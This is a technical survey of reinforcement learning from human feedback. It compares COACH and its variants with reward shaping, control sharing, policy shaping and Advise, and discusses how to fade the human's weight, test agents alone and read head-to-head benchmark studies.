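|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Task reward plus +1 for each right action | Avoided ending the episode | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
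| Advantage under the current policy | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH was the only one of the three that worked with every kind of feedback, provided it had a trace for the task reward. The setup in the last row favours COACH because the program computed exact advantages, which a person watching the agent can only guess.

### A robot and a room in Minecraft

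MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball and backing away from it, in under two minutes each, including the time spent checking them. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts.

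For one of those two, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to a cylinder, and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it. The +4 press used a second trace with λ = 0.9999, which fades so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight. Having two traces let the trainer choose between judging a moment and judging a whole sequence.

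The demonstration is qualitative. The trainer was one of the researchers, and the robot received hand-designed image features. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the score of the chosen action directly, the form that Najar and Chetouani give for a standard actor-critic. In the two-action example, this variant raises z by 1 after either draw, so π(A) passes one half after three draws instead of eight expected updates. But the variant also makes indiscriminate praise harmful. If the trainer gives +1 for both actions, the expected step is 0 for the policy-gradient update but 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for the variant, because the agent picks B more often. Part of the robot's speed may come from this variant, so its training time is not a reliable estimate of how fast the policy-gradient version learns.

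Deep COACH, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, uses a neural network that takes raw images as input. To save the trainer's time, the researchers first trained most of the network to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from random play, then froze that part so that feedback trained only two small layers. Each feedback signal ended a window of up to ten recent steps, which the program stored and replayed in batches.

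Two of the researchers trained the agent in a 10-by-10 room in Minecraft, with the game slowed down to give them time to react. The agent had to find a gold block in one task and patrol the edge of the room clockwise in the other. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes of training and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Over five runs, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block consistently, but the original COACH with a linear policy did not. Over three runs of the patrol, Deep COACH circled the room, while Deep TAMER stopped often. Most of the early signals in the block task were negative, and feedback tapered off in both tasks as the agent improved.

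Deep COACH always executes its most probable action, because random switching would confuse the trainer. A strong bonus keeps the action probabilities nearly equal, so a few feedback signals can change which action is most probable. This combination makes the agent responsive but breaks the importance weights. If the top action has a probability of 0.4, the program stores 0.4 even though the action was certain to be chosen, so the denominator is again wrong. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they note that the theory requires random sampling.

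Replaying old feedback also causes a problem that importance weights cannot fix. Praise for a middling action was right when the agent was bad, but replaying it once the agent has improved pulls the agent away from the best action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in D-COACH, which therefore keeps only a small store of recent feedback. Despite its name, D-COACH differs from COACH in that the teacher says in which direction to change an action, and the policy imitates the corrected action.

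### When the feedback is not an advantage

COACH is called "convergent" because its update follows the true policy gradient and reaches a local optimum if the average signal for each action equals its advantage, or differs from it by an amount that depends only on the state. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, 2021) studied what happens when people's feedback doesn't meet this condition.

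They considered a trainer who rewards each step by its immediate value and leaves the agent to work out the long-term value. From a starting state, going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is better only if the discount factor γ is above 0.6. COACH doesn't use γ. With a trace that never fades, it compares 14 with 10 and goes left even when γ is 0.5 and right is better. With no trace, it compares 4 with 10 and goes right even when γ is 0.99 and left is better.

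Setting λ equal to γ would fix this example. Shah and colleagues object that γ also gives less weight to states the agent reaches later. With γ = 0.9, an update at the tenth step should count 0.35 times as much as one at the start, but COACH counts both equally. This matters when one set of parameters has to serve many states, because the agent may trade off early states against late ones incorrectly. The objection is fairly mild, since many ordinary policy-gradient programs leave out the same factor.

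Their repair, E-COACH, keeps a trace that never fades within an episode and multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ:

θ ← θ + η · γᵗ · f · e

The expected update is then the same as in REINFORCE with the feedback as the reward. From this they prove convergence for immediate rewards, for advantages, and for a trainer who gives 1 for each right action and 0 for a wrong one. In the proof for advantages, the advantages of later actions average zero under the current policy, so they add noise to an earlier action's credit but no bias. A long trace therefore need not cause loops. A designer with a feedback model can get the same property by subtracting from h its average under the policy in each state.

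The case for replacing COACH with E-COACH is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that COACH can behave suboptimally under all three types of feedback, but the body of the paper says that it should converge when the feedback is an advantage. For right-or-wrong feedback, the paper attributes the problem to the missing discount factor, but the trainer's intended policy earns the most approval at any γ if the episode never ends. The grid experiment compared E-COACH with Q-learning and TAMER, but not with the original COACH.

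E-COACH can also bring back the loops. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback sums approvals over an infinite horizon, so if the approvals stop when the agent reaches the goal, it again gains more by pacing than by finishing. Discounting also makes real-time training awkward. With γ = 0.99 and 30 decisions a second, a press eight seconds into an episode has less than a tenth of the weight of one at the start.

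### Mistakes the task reward cannot correct

COACH ignores the task reward, so the agent can become only as good as the trainer's judgement. If the trainer in the two-action example mixes up A and B, the expected step is −0.18 and the agent permanently stops choosing A. Random mistakes do less damage if there is enough feedback. At C = 0.6, the average signal for a correct action is 0.2 instead of 1, so the agent learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

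Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, tested this by flipping up to 40% of the signals from a scripted teacher. On a pole-balancing task with 40% wrong feedback, Deep COACH still learned slowly when feedback was unlimited, but its performance got worse over time when feedback was limited. Their method trains a classifier on a few correct labels, then reverses the signals that differ most from the classifier's predictions. The agent then learned well with 30% wrong feedback in three tasks, and less reliably with 40%. But the method requires the error rate as an input. It also assumes that each action in a state has one correct label, so a trainer who praises a middling action early and punishes it later would appear to be making errors.

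The trainer also has to know how the agent usually behaves. An agent that always executes its top action looks the same whether that action has a probability of 0.4 or 0.99. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell if their feedback improved a policy.

COACH also can't teach an action that the agent never tries. If A starts with a probability of 0.01, it takes about 56 expected updates for that probability to pass one half. When there are many actions, punishing the one the agent usually takes doesn't show it which of the others to take.

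### Adding the signal to a task advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues expected that COACH could easily include the task reward but left this to future work. The simplest way is to add the two:

θ ← θ + η · (Adv(s, a) + β · f) · ∇log π(a | s)

In the two-action example with β = 1, the expected step is 0.27, the same as in reward shaping. The methods differ in longer tasks because the critic in this method learns from the task reward alone, so approval can't make it overvalue pacing, and it doesn't have to readjust when the trainer stops. The task reward can also outweigh the trainer's mistakes. If the trainer mixes up A and B, the expected step is 0.09 × (1 − 2β), which is still towards A if β is below 0.5. A program that standardises its task advantages should add the feedback afterwards, so that β = 1 makes one approval count as much as one standard deviation of the task advantage.

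*MIMESIS* (2026) uses a related combination to train agents that converse with simulated users. Its base algorithm, GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The advantage applies to a whole turn, so notes written after the response add a separate signal for each token (a word or word fragment). The notes can reflect the simulated user's later reaction. The paper gives a sufficient condition for one step with the notes to yield a higher expected return than the same step without them.

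Another way to estimate the advantage is to ask several people. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates advantages from the judgements of M evaluators and uses them in a policy gradient. The part of its error bound due to human feedback is proportional to √(log M / M), so going from 10 evaluators to 100 reduces that part by a factor of about 2.2. The bound covers the error from sampling too few people, but adding evaluators would not remove a mistake that most of them share.

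## Fading the human's weight and testing the agent alone

Reward shaping, control sharing and policy shaping all use a human weight β. In most applications β must eventually reach zero, because the trainer leaves or the feedback model goes out of date. A designer has to choose where β starts and how it falls, and then test what the agent can do with β at zero.

### What a given β does

Halving β has a different effect in each method. In reward shaping, it halves the reward added for an approved action. In control sharing, it halves the share of steps on which the favoured action replaces the agent's choice. In policy shaping, if β = 1 means full-strength feedback, the program multiplies π by π_F^β, so halving β takes the square root of the factor by which feedback changes the odds.

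In the two-action example, the agent picks A with probability 0.1. At full strength, three approvals at C = 0.8 multiply the odds of A by 64. For reward shaping, the person approves of A and disapproves of B.

| β | Control sharing: chance of A | Policy shaping: chance of A | Reward shaping: chance of A | Reward shaping: gap between the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 3 |
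| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone tried four to six values of each method's parameter, all powers of ten, and reported results for the best one. A designer with a live trainer can rarely do a separate run for every value, so in 2012 Knox and Stone plotted performance across the full range they tested. β ran from 0.001 to 1,000 for reward shaping and action biasing, and from 0.25 to 5 for control sharing. They compared the methods by their worst result, by how wide a range of values helped, and by whether any value worked on both tasks. The methods that affect only the choice of action did best on these measures. On pole balancing, even the best β they tried for reward shaping made no significant difference.

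Useful weights for action biasing went up to about 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in pole balancing. These weights are less extreme than they look, because the value estimates in Mountain Car started at about −120 and h ranged from −2 to 2. The logits of a softmax policy often differ by only a few units, so the same weights do not carry over to a policy-gradient agent. With β = 100, a difference of 0.1 in h would multiply the odds by about 22,000. The designer can instead set β by deciding how much one clear approval should change the odds. If a difference of 1 in h should multiply them by 4, β is log 4, or about 1.39.

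For control sharing, the upper end of the range for β was near 2 in Mountain Car and 1 in pole balancing. β is the probability that the feedback model chooses the action, and it decayed after each episode, so starting above 1 keeps the feedback model in full control for longer. If β starts at 2 and loses 2% per episode, full control lasts about 35 episodes.

Wei and colleagues measured how much tuning matters by comparing Deep Policy Shaping with DQN-TAMER, whose weight on the predicted feedback fades over time. The next table shows total reward relative to the same learner without feedback, first for the best of ten settings and then averaged over 100 random settings.

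| Correct feedback | Deep Policy Shaping, best | Deep Policy Shaping, average | DQN-TAMER, best | DQN-TAMER, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +35% | +16% | +25% | +5% |
| 75% | +15% | +4% | +1% | +1% |
| 60% | +6% | −2% | +11% | −6% |

With 60% correct feedback, DQN-TAMER gave a statistically significant gain at its best setting but a significant loss on average across settings. The settings differed in the feedback network's learning rate and regularisation as well as the speed of fading, so the speed of fading explains only part of the difference.

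### Fading on a schedule

The simplest schedule multiplies β by a constant after each episode. Knox and Stone used 0.98 in 2010, which gives a half-life of

log 0.5 / log 0.98 ≈ 34 episodes

About 13% of the weight remains after 100 episodes and 1% after 228. Doubling the starting weight delays the fade by one half-life. With action biasing, a weight that starts at 100 is still 1 after 228 episodes, which is substantial for a softmax policy.

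In Knox and Stone's 2010 comparison of eight methods, three of the four that beat the unassisted learner had a weight that decayed in this way, and none of the four worst did. They concluded that fading the weight out slowly and smoothly was associated with good results. This is only a correlation, because the eight methods also differed in where they used the feedback.

A schedule can count steps instead of episodes, which matters if episodes get shorter as the agent improves. In Deep Policy Shaping, the range for the feedback network's output narrows with each step t, running from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w, where w = 0.5 · αᵗ. Wei and colleagues drew α from the range 0.99997 to 0.999997, so the width takes between about 23,000 and 231,000 steps to halve. When the feedback stopped after 10,000 steps, at least 74% of the original width remained.

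Narrowing the range affects confident feedback first. Suppose the network outputs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for three actions. Once the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6, the first two both become 0.6, so the feedback no longer distinguishes the best action from the second best. Lowering an exponent towards zero instead weakens all preferences but keeps their order.

Fading a potential-based reward requires more care because, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, multiplying the finished bonus by a changing weight breaks the guarantee. Suppose the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 while the weight is 1, and returns when the weight is 0.5. Without discounting, it gains 10 and loses 5, so the round trip earns 5. The program should instead put the weight inside the potential, as γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w is the weight on leaving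 s and w′ the weight on arriving at s′. Changing the weight only between episodes also avoids the problem, because the potential stays fixed within each episode.

The same survey found no general theory of how fast such a signal should change, so designers choose the rate by trial and error.

### Fading by state

To set a fixed schedule, the designer has to know when the human will train the agent. If the weight decays by 2% per episode and the trainer first arrives at episode 200, the weight will have fallen to 1.8% of its original value. Resetting β for the whole task would not be a good solution, because the feedback model would also influence states the trainer has never commented on.

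Knox and Stone addressed this in 2012 with what they called an eligibility module, which gives the feedback more weight in states similar to those where training recently took place. The program describes each state by features with values fᵢ between 0 and 1, and keeps a trace eᵢ for each feature. While training is on, it updates each trace by

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2 · fᵢ)

While training is off, it multiplies every trace by a decay factor below 1. The weight in the current state is

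β = c · Σᵢ eᵢfᵢ / Σᵢ fᵢ

where c is the largest weight allowed. Suppose c is 1 and there are two features, one for each half of a track. The trainer has been working on the left half, so the traces are 0.8 and 0. In a state with features 0.9 and 0.1, β is 0.72. In a state on the right, with features 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.08.

Knox and Stone chose values of c near the top of the useful ranges in their sweep. For action biasing they used 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in pole balancing, and for control sharing they used 2 and 1 respectively. The features described both the state and the action for action biasing but only the state for control sharing, because the probability of handing over control cannot depend on which action the agent will take. Before any human training, all traces are zero and the agent follows its own policy, so a trainer who arrives late can see what it has already learned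 and correct only its mistakes.

The module has two weaknesses. The traces rise whenever training is on, even if the trainer gives no feedback, so β can be high where there is little feedback. The traces also fade with time rather than with visits, so the weight for a rarely visited state may be gone before the agent returns to it.

A policy-gradient agent also needs c to stay below 1. With c = 2, the feedback model chooses every action once the weighted average of the traces passes 0.5. The other actions then have zero probability under μ, so importance weights fail. Because β now changes from step to step, the program must store it, or the resulting μ, with each action.

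To test the module, one of the researchers trained agents that were also learning from the task reward. In Mountain Car, the researcher trained the agent for its first 16 episodes, or for 12 episodes after it had practised alone for 20. In pole balancing, the researcher trained it for its first 12 episodes, or for 8 after 25 alone. A session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in pole balancing, and each condition had only three runs.

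Both action biasing and control sharing earned more reward than the unassisted learner in all conditions, although three runs were too few to show statistical significance. The weakest result, control sharing with late training in pole balancing, was almost twice the unassisted learner's reward. Training from the start gave more reward over the whole run than late training. But when Knox and Stone compared equal numbers of episodes counted from the start of training, agents that had first practised alone did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer training episodes. A trainer who starts late therefore has no reason to discard what the agent has already learned.

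### Letting agreement or performance set the weight

Knox and Stone describe another approach, a 2011 method by Mohan Sridharan that sets β so that the feedback gets more weight the more often the agent and the feedback model prefer the same action. This offers some protection against a bad trainer, whose advice will conflict more with what the agent has learned as the agent becomes competent.

Weighting the feedback by the agent's agreement with the trainer has the same weakness as the earlier estimates of C. An untrained agent disagrees with a correct trainer, so the feedback would get little weight when the agent most needs it. Once the agent has learned the task, the feedback would get a high weight but add little. Agreement therefore works better as a limit on β later in training than as a replacement for fading.

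The weight can also depend on the agent's performance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 method in which a second learner, the teacher, adjusts the weights of the added rewards as the agent's ability changes. It improved on manually designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. A simpler rule is to lower β by one step only after the agent has kept its score from falling in a test without feedback.

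### What fading restores and what it leaves behind

As β falls to zero in reward shaping, the agent goes back to learning from the task reward alone, but it keeps its current policy, including any bad habits. Suppose the trainer mixes up A and B, so that with β = 1 the shaped reward favours B by 1. After about 94 expected updates, π(A) has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. Once the bonus is gone, the agent needs about 110 updates from the task reward to raise π(A) above one half. In a longer task, it may never recover, because it no longer visits the states where it would learn that the habit is wrong.

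An agent can also lose good behaviour as the weight fades. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (ADOPS, 2025) tested a falling weight from PIES, but applied it to an exploration bonus instead of the choice of action. The weight reached zero halfway through training. The agent performed well at first, got rapidly worse as the weight approached zero, and never recovered. The test used one decay rate and a bonus computed by a program, so the result may not apply to human approval. But it shows that a policy can depend on a reward bonus even though removing the bonus doesn't itself change the policy's parameters. If the task reward is too rare to support the behaviour, further updates can undo it. The critic also needs time to adjust, because it has learned to predict rewards that the agent no longer receives.

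In control sharing and policy shaping, the task reward measures success throughout, so fading the human's weight leaves the goal unchanged and only brings μ back to π. This removes the mismatch in the update but can reveal that π is a poor policy. In the earlier example with three approvals, the agent had a 95% chance of choosing A with the feedback and a 23% chance without it.

Gradual fading can prevent that gap. In the next table, the agent starts from the same three approvals and makes 14 updates through μ. In the second row, the exponent β falls in equal steps from 1, reaching zero after the last update.

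| Treatment | Chance of A during the last update | π(A) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback at full strength | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Feedback fading to zero | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| No feedback | 0.45 | 0.51 |

As the feedback weakens, the agent makes more mistakes, so it can learn from the task reward again. It ends up better than the unassisted agent and picks A 74% of the time during training. But the fade has to match the speed of learning. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 1, the same fade leaves π(A) at only 0.13.

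With importance weights, control sharing already trains the agent to act without the person, so fading mainly controls how quickly performance drops while π catches up. Fading also gives the agent experience of states the person used to steer it away from. It cannot remove drift that uncorrected updates have already caused.

### Testing the agent alone

A training curve from an assisted agent mixes its own ability with the person's help. The following test separates them:

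1. Save a copy of the policy at regular points, for example after every tenth of the training.
2. Turn off learning and all human influence in the copy, including overrides, the feedback term in the action probabilities, and any safety blocker that will not stay in place.
3. Let the copy choose actions as the finished agent will. If π(A) is 0.6, sampling picks A 60% of the time, while taking the most probable action always picks A.
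4. Run it from the task's normal starting states and, separately, from states where the person used to step in.
5. Record only the task reward.
6. Repeat the episodes with the human influence on, and compare the two scores.

If the feedback model will stay in place after training, the agent's score with the model is the one that matters, but its score alone still shows how it would perform if the model failed.

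The test compares the agent with the same learner trained without feedback, given as much experience and tuning, and with the feedback model alone, which always takes the action with the highest h. Knox and Stone counted a method as fully successful only if it beat both in reward over the whole run and at the end. An agent that beats the unassisted learner but not the feedback model has not gained enough from the task reward to justify combining it with feedback.

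The unassisted run should also continue for longer, to show whether feedback leads to a better policy or only reaches the same one sooner. Knox and Stone gave SARSA(λ) 1,000 Mountain Car episodes, twice as many as the assisted agents. Almost all the methods that had beaten it after 500 episodes still outperformed it.

Performance at the end of a run is a fair substitute for testing the agent alone only if the human's weight has fallen almost to zero. In the 2010 experiments, a weight that fell by 2% per episode was at 0.03% of its starting value by episode 400, so the last 100 episodes measured agents acting with almost no human influence. The pole-balancing runs in 2012 lasted only 150 episodes. At the same rate of decay, an action-biasing weight that started at 100 would still have been about 5 in the last few episodes.

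A run with deliberately misleading feedback shows how much damage a poor trainer could do. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* recommends at least one such run, with enough random seeds to separate the effect from chance. If a policy succeeds about 50% of the time, testing it for 100 episodes measures its success rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Running more episodes reduces that error but doesn't show how much the result would vary if the agent were trained again.

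### What to log during training

The test shows whether the agent can manage alone, and three running measurements help to explain a bad result.

For control sharing, it is useful to log the share of steps on which the person or the feedback model overrode the agent. If a random switch decides who acts, this share is always β, so it is more useful to log how often the agent would have chosen differently, which is the average of 1 − π(a*). If a person decides when to take over, a falling share can mean that the agent has improved or that the person has stopped paying attention.

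For control sharing and policy shaping, log the divergence between μ and π:

D = Σ_a μ(a | s) · log(μ(a | s) / π(a | s))

D is zero when the two distributions are the same. It also falls to zero whenever β does, even if the agent has learned nothing, so the program should calculate it with the feedback at full strength. In the example with three approvals, D starts at 1.66. After 14 updates it is 1.21 without fading and 0.45 with fading, so the agent trained with fading has absorbed more of the feedback.

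With reward shaping, it helps to log how much of the return comes from the added reward. In the earlier walking example, an agent that starts one step from the finish and completes the walk earns 11 points, 1 of them from approval, while an agent that paces forever gets its entire return from approval. When rewards can be negative, separate totals for the task reward and the added reward are easier to interpret than a percentage.

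| Reading | Likely failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High score with feedback, low score alone | The feedback is doing the policy's work | Fade earlier, or correct the update for μ |
| Full-strength divergence stays high | The policy is not absorbing the feedback, or the feedback is wrong | Check the feedback against the task reward, then fade more slowly |
| Added reward rises, task reward does not | The agent is collecting approval instead of doing the task | Lower β or use a potential |
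| Overrides become rarer, score alone does not improve | The trainer is tired or has lowered their standards | Give the trainer a break and recheck some earlier judgements |
| Score alone collapses as β nears zero | The task reward is too rare, or the critic is out of date | Restore the last good copy and fade more slowly |
| Score alone stays below the unassisted run | The feedback is misleading, or the update is biased | Check the stored probabilities, then measure C |
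| Score alone matches the feedback model but never passes it | The agent is copying the trainer's limits | Lower β or any imitation loss |
| Good from normal starts, poor from states where the person stepped in | The agent has not learned to recover | Start some training episodes in those states |

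## What head-to-head experiments say about the choice

Researchers often conclude that influencing an agent's actions is better than changing its reward. Najar and Chetouani draw this conclusion from three studies, and *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024) repeats it. Two of the three, by Knox and Stone and by Griffith and colleagues, trained value-based learners on small tasks. Whether their results apply to a policy-gradient agent depends on why each method did well or badly.

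### Mountain Car and pole balancing

In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone used two feedback models from a group of 19 trainers, the best and one of middling quality. They combined each with SARSA(λ) in eight ways and ran every combination at least 30 times for 500 episodes. Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both models. Control sharing came second with significantly less, although the two were about equal over the last 100 episodes. Reward shaping also beat the unassisted learner, as did Q augmentation, which adds h to the value estimates both when choosing an action and when updating.

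In 2012, Knox and Stone tested these four methods again on Mountain Car and also on pole balancing, using a single feedback model that one of them had trained. A method fully succeeded only if it beat both the unassisted learner and the feedback model alone, in total reward and at the end of the run. The next table shows the results at each method's best β.

| Method | Mountain Car | Pole balancing |
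|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Control sharing | Met all four criteria | Met all four criteria |
| Q augmentation | Beat the unassisted learner, but beat the feedback model only at the end | Met all four criteria, with significantly less reward than the two methods above |
| Reward shaping | Beat the unassisted learner, but beat the feedback model only at the end | No significant difference from the unassisted learner |

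Knox and Stone concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it altered the value update. Affecting the choice directly should also help a policy-gradient agent, since reward shaping does little for an action the agent rarely tries. But the finding about altering the update does not apply to such an agent, because its update, unlike SARSA's, needs a correction when something other than its policy picks the actions.

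The ranking also depended on the learner's starting value estimates. Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step, so if every estimate starts at 0, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it. When feedback steered the agent towards good actions, the estimates for those actions fell first, and the agent then preferred the others. With this optimistic start, only reward shaping consistently improved on the unassisted learner's final performance. Almost every method did better when the estimates started at about −120. In a policy-gradient agent, a critic that overestimates a state has a similar effect unless the designer corrects the update.

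Potential-based shaping had the least effect of the eight methods Knox and Stone tested in 2010. They used the highest h in each state as that state's potential. They suggested that trainers' signals show which action is better in a given state but give little information about which states are better. This explanation concerns the feedback, so it applies to any learner.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

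Griffith and colleagues used a 5-by-5 Pac-Man grid with one ghost and a 4-by-4 Frogger grid with two cars. A simulated teacher labelled the agent's last action right or wrong. Each score below is the average reward gained over an unassisted Bayesian Q-learner for 300 episodes, as a fraction of the highest possible reward.

The published table contradicts the text about two of the conditions. It gives L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 for "reduced consistency" and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 for "reduced frequency", but the text defines them the other way round. The names are probably right and the values swapped, because the text also cites the Pac-Man scores listed under "reduced consistency" as the extreme case of that condition. If the table's values were right, perfect labels on a tenth of the actions would have hurt most of the methods in Pac-Man, and nearly random labels would have helped them. The table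 below follows the text.

| Actions labelled (L) | Labels correct (C) | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 100% | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 55% | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| 100% | 55% | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| 10% | 100% | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
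| 10% | 100% | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 80% | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| 50% | 80% | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight rows. The table does not show that methods acting on the agent's choice are better in general, because reward shaping beat control sharing in every row and never scored more than 0.14 below action biasing. The larger difference was between Advise, which treats a label as evidence, and the other three methods, which convert it into a number on the scale of rewards.

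The design also favoured Advise. The simulated teacher made independent errors at a fixed rate, as Advise assumes, and Advise was given the true rate. Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods' settings with perfect feedback and kept them for the noisier conditions, though they acknowledged that other settings might have done better there. The first two rows are therefore the fairest comparison, and Advise has a clear lead in both.

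In a larger Frogger game, with a 6-by-6 grid, four cars and 33,360 labelled states, Advise still improved on the unassisted learner over 50,000 episodes. The other three methods made almost no difference, because their feedback weights faded before the agent had learned enough. The same would happen to a policy-gradient agent, since a weight that fades with time does not depend on how much evidence the labels contain.

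In Frogger, reward shaping could also trap the agent in endless loops when a label was worth more than 1 point, so Griffith and colleagues set the value to 1. In Pac-Man, where they set it to 100, the agent also moved back and forth between neighbouring squares, but the approaching ghost drove it away. A policy-gradient agent that maximises the same shaped reward has the same incentive to loop.

Only part of Advise's advantage carries over to a policy-gradient agent. Counting labels as evidence works with any learner, but the case for multiplying the result by π is weaker for this kind of agent, as explained earlier.

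### Why the studies disagree about control sharing

Control sharing met every criterion in Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments but came last in every row of Griffith and colleagues' table. The two studies used the same switching rule but different feedback.

Knox and Stone's feedback model was fully trained before the agent started and rated every action in every state, whereas Griffith and colleagues stored labels only for actions the agent had tried. If a state has four actions and the teacher has called one wrong, the other three are tied. If control sharing breaks ties at random, following the labels leads it to the best action one time in three, even if the agent has already learned from its rewards which action is best. Action biasing uses both sources by adding the label to the agent's own estimates. This difference may be why control sharing trailed even with perfect labels. Griffith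 and colleagues point out that control sharing follows one source at a time, even if the switching probability is exactly right.

The weight was also updated differently. In 2010, Knox and Stone started it at 1 and reduced it by 2% after each episode. In Griffith and colleagues' version, it rose by 1 with every label and decayed by 0.001 on other steps. One label was therefore enough to give the feedback full control, and in states that the agent visited often, new labels could arrive faster than the weight decayed. When 45% of the labels were wrong, an agent using control sharing could keep repeating a bad action that the teacher had approved by mistake. Advise would have multiplied that action's odds by only 0.55/0.45 = 1.22.

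A third study supports this explanation. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ran a Q-learner on a Pac-Man grid of the same size, also with L = 1 and C = 0.55. Control sharing did better than the unassisted learner. The teacher named one of the four actions as best, which gave that action a positive value and the other three a negative one. A teacher who is right 55% of the time does far better than the 25% expected by chance. If the errors are spread evenly over the other actions, the named action is 3.7 times as likely to be best as any one of them.

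All of this concerns how the agent chooses actions, so it applies to policy-gradient agents too. Control sharing suits a teacher or feedback model that can reliably identify the best available action. When the feedback is scattered labels of right and wrong, action biasing or policy shaping makes better use of what the agent has already learned.

### When many of the labels are wrong

The runs described earlier compare Deep Policy Shaping with DQN-TAMER. Both methods influence the agent's choice of action directly, so the comparison cannot show whether either is better than reward shaping. Wei and colleagues simulated the teacher with a trained network that labeled an action as right if the action's estimated value was within 2.5% of the best. The simulated teacher gave about 1,000 labels in the first 10,000 steps.

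| Correct labels | Lead of Deep Policy Shaping at the best of ten settings | Lead averaged over 100 random settings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7%, not significant | 11%, significant |
| 75% | 14.2%, significant | 4%, not significant |
| 60% | −4.2%, not significant | 5%, not significant |

The significant result at 75% is weak, because the overall test across the three learners narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Deep Policy Shaping was also given the true share of correct labels, which its noise-aware loss uses, while DQN-TAMER had no comparable setting. The comparison at 100% is therefore the fairest, because there were no wrong labels to correct. The noise-aware loss is part of the feedback model, so a policy-gradient agent could use it equally well, but the gain in learning speed might differ.

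Yu and colleagues found that errors in the advice could reverse the usual ranking. In pole balancing, which has two actions, they gave the Q-learner advice at every step. When the advice was right half the time, all four of Knox and Stone's methods did badly, and control sharing never converged. When it was right 51% of the time, reward shaping did slightly better than the unassisted learner, while action biasing and control sharing did far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation.

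The jump between 50% and 51% may be noise, since each result averages only 20 runs and the advice contained almost no information in either case. But the reversal makes sense, because bad advice that controls the next action can make the pole fall immediately, while random approval and disapproval added to the reward tend to cancel out over many steps. They still make the updates noisier, and when Yu and colleagues increased the size of the human signal from 10 to 100, even a few errors did much more harm to reward shaping.

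For a policy-gradient agent, the immediate harm to behaviour would be the same, but the harm to learning would also depend on whether the designer corrects the update.

Yu and colleagues also had ten volunteers train agents, five times each. In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing were more efficient than reward shaping and Q augmentation. In pole balancing, all four methods did about equally well and only slightly better than the unassisted learner. People also trained the Pac-Man agent better than the simulated teacher did, as Cederborg and colleagues had found. *Interactive RL via Online Human Demonstrations* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same advantage for action biasing and control sharing with real people, but gives no figures.

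### Choosing a method during training

Since no method won everywhere, Yu and colleagues had the program choose among the four:

1. At the start of each episode, it picks a method at random, favouring those with higher scores.
2. It runs the whole episode with that method and adds up the task reward.
3. For each of the four methods, it multiplies together the probabilities that the method would have given to the actions actually taken.
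4. It moves each method's score towards the episode's reward, by an amount proportional to that product.

The third step lets one episode update the scores of several methods, but only if they would have behaved almost identically. In Pac-Man, the learner took its preferred action with probability 0.925 and each of the other three with probability 0.025. A single disagreement therefore reduces a method's share of the update by a factor of 37.

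In Pac-Man, the adaptive program learned faster than any single method when the simulated teacher advised on 10% of steps and was right 80% of the time. It also did best in that game with real people, and it used action biasing most often until the agent converged. Yu and colleagues suggest that occasional episodes with reward shaping or Q augmentation protected the agent from the teacher's mistakes.

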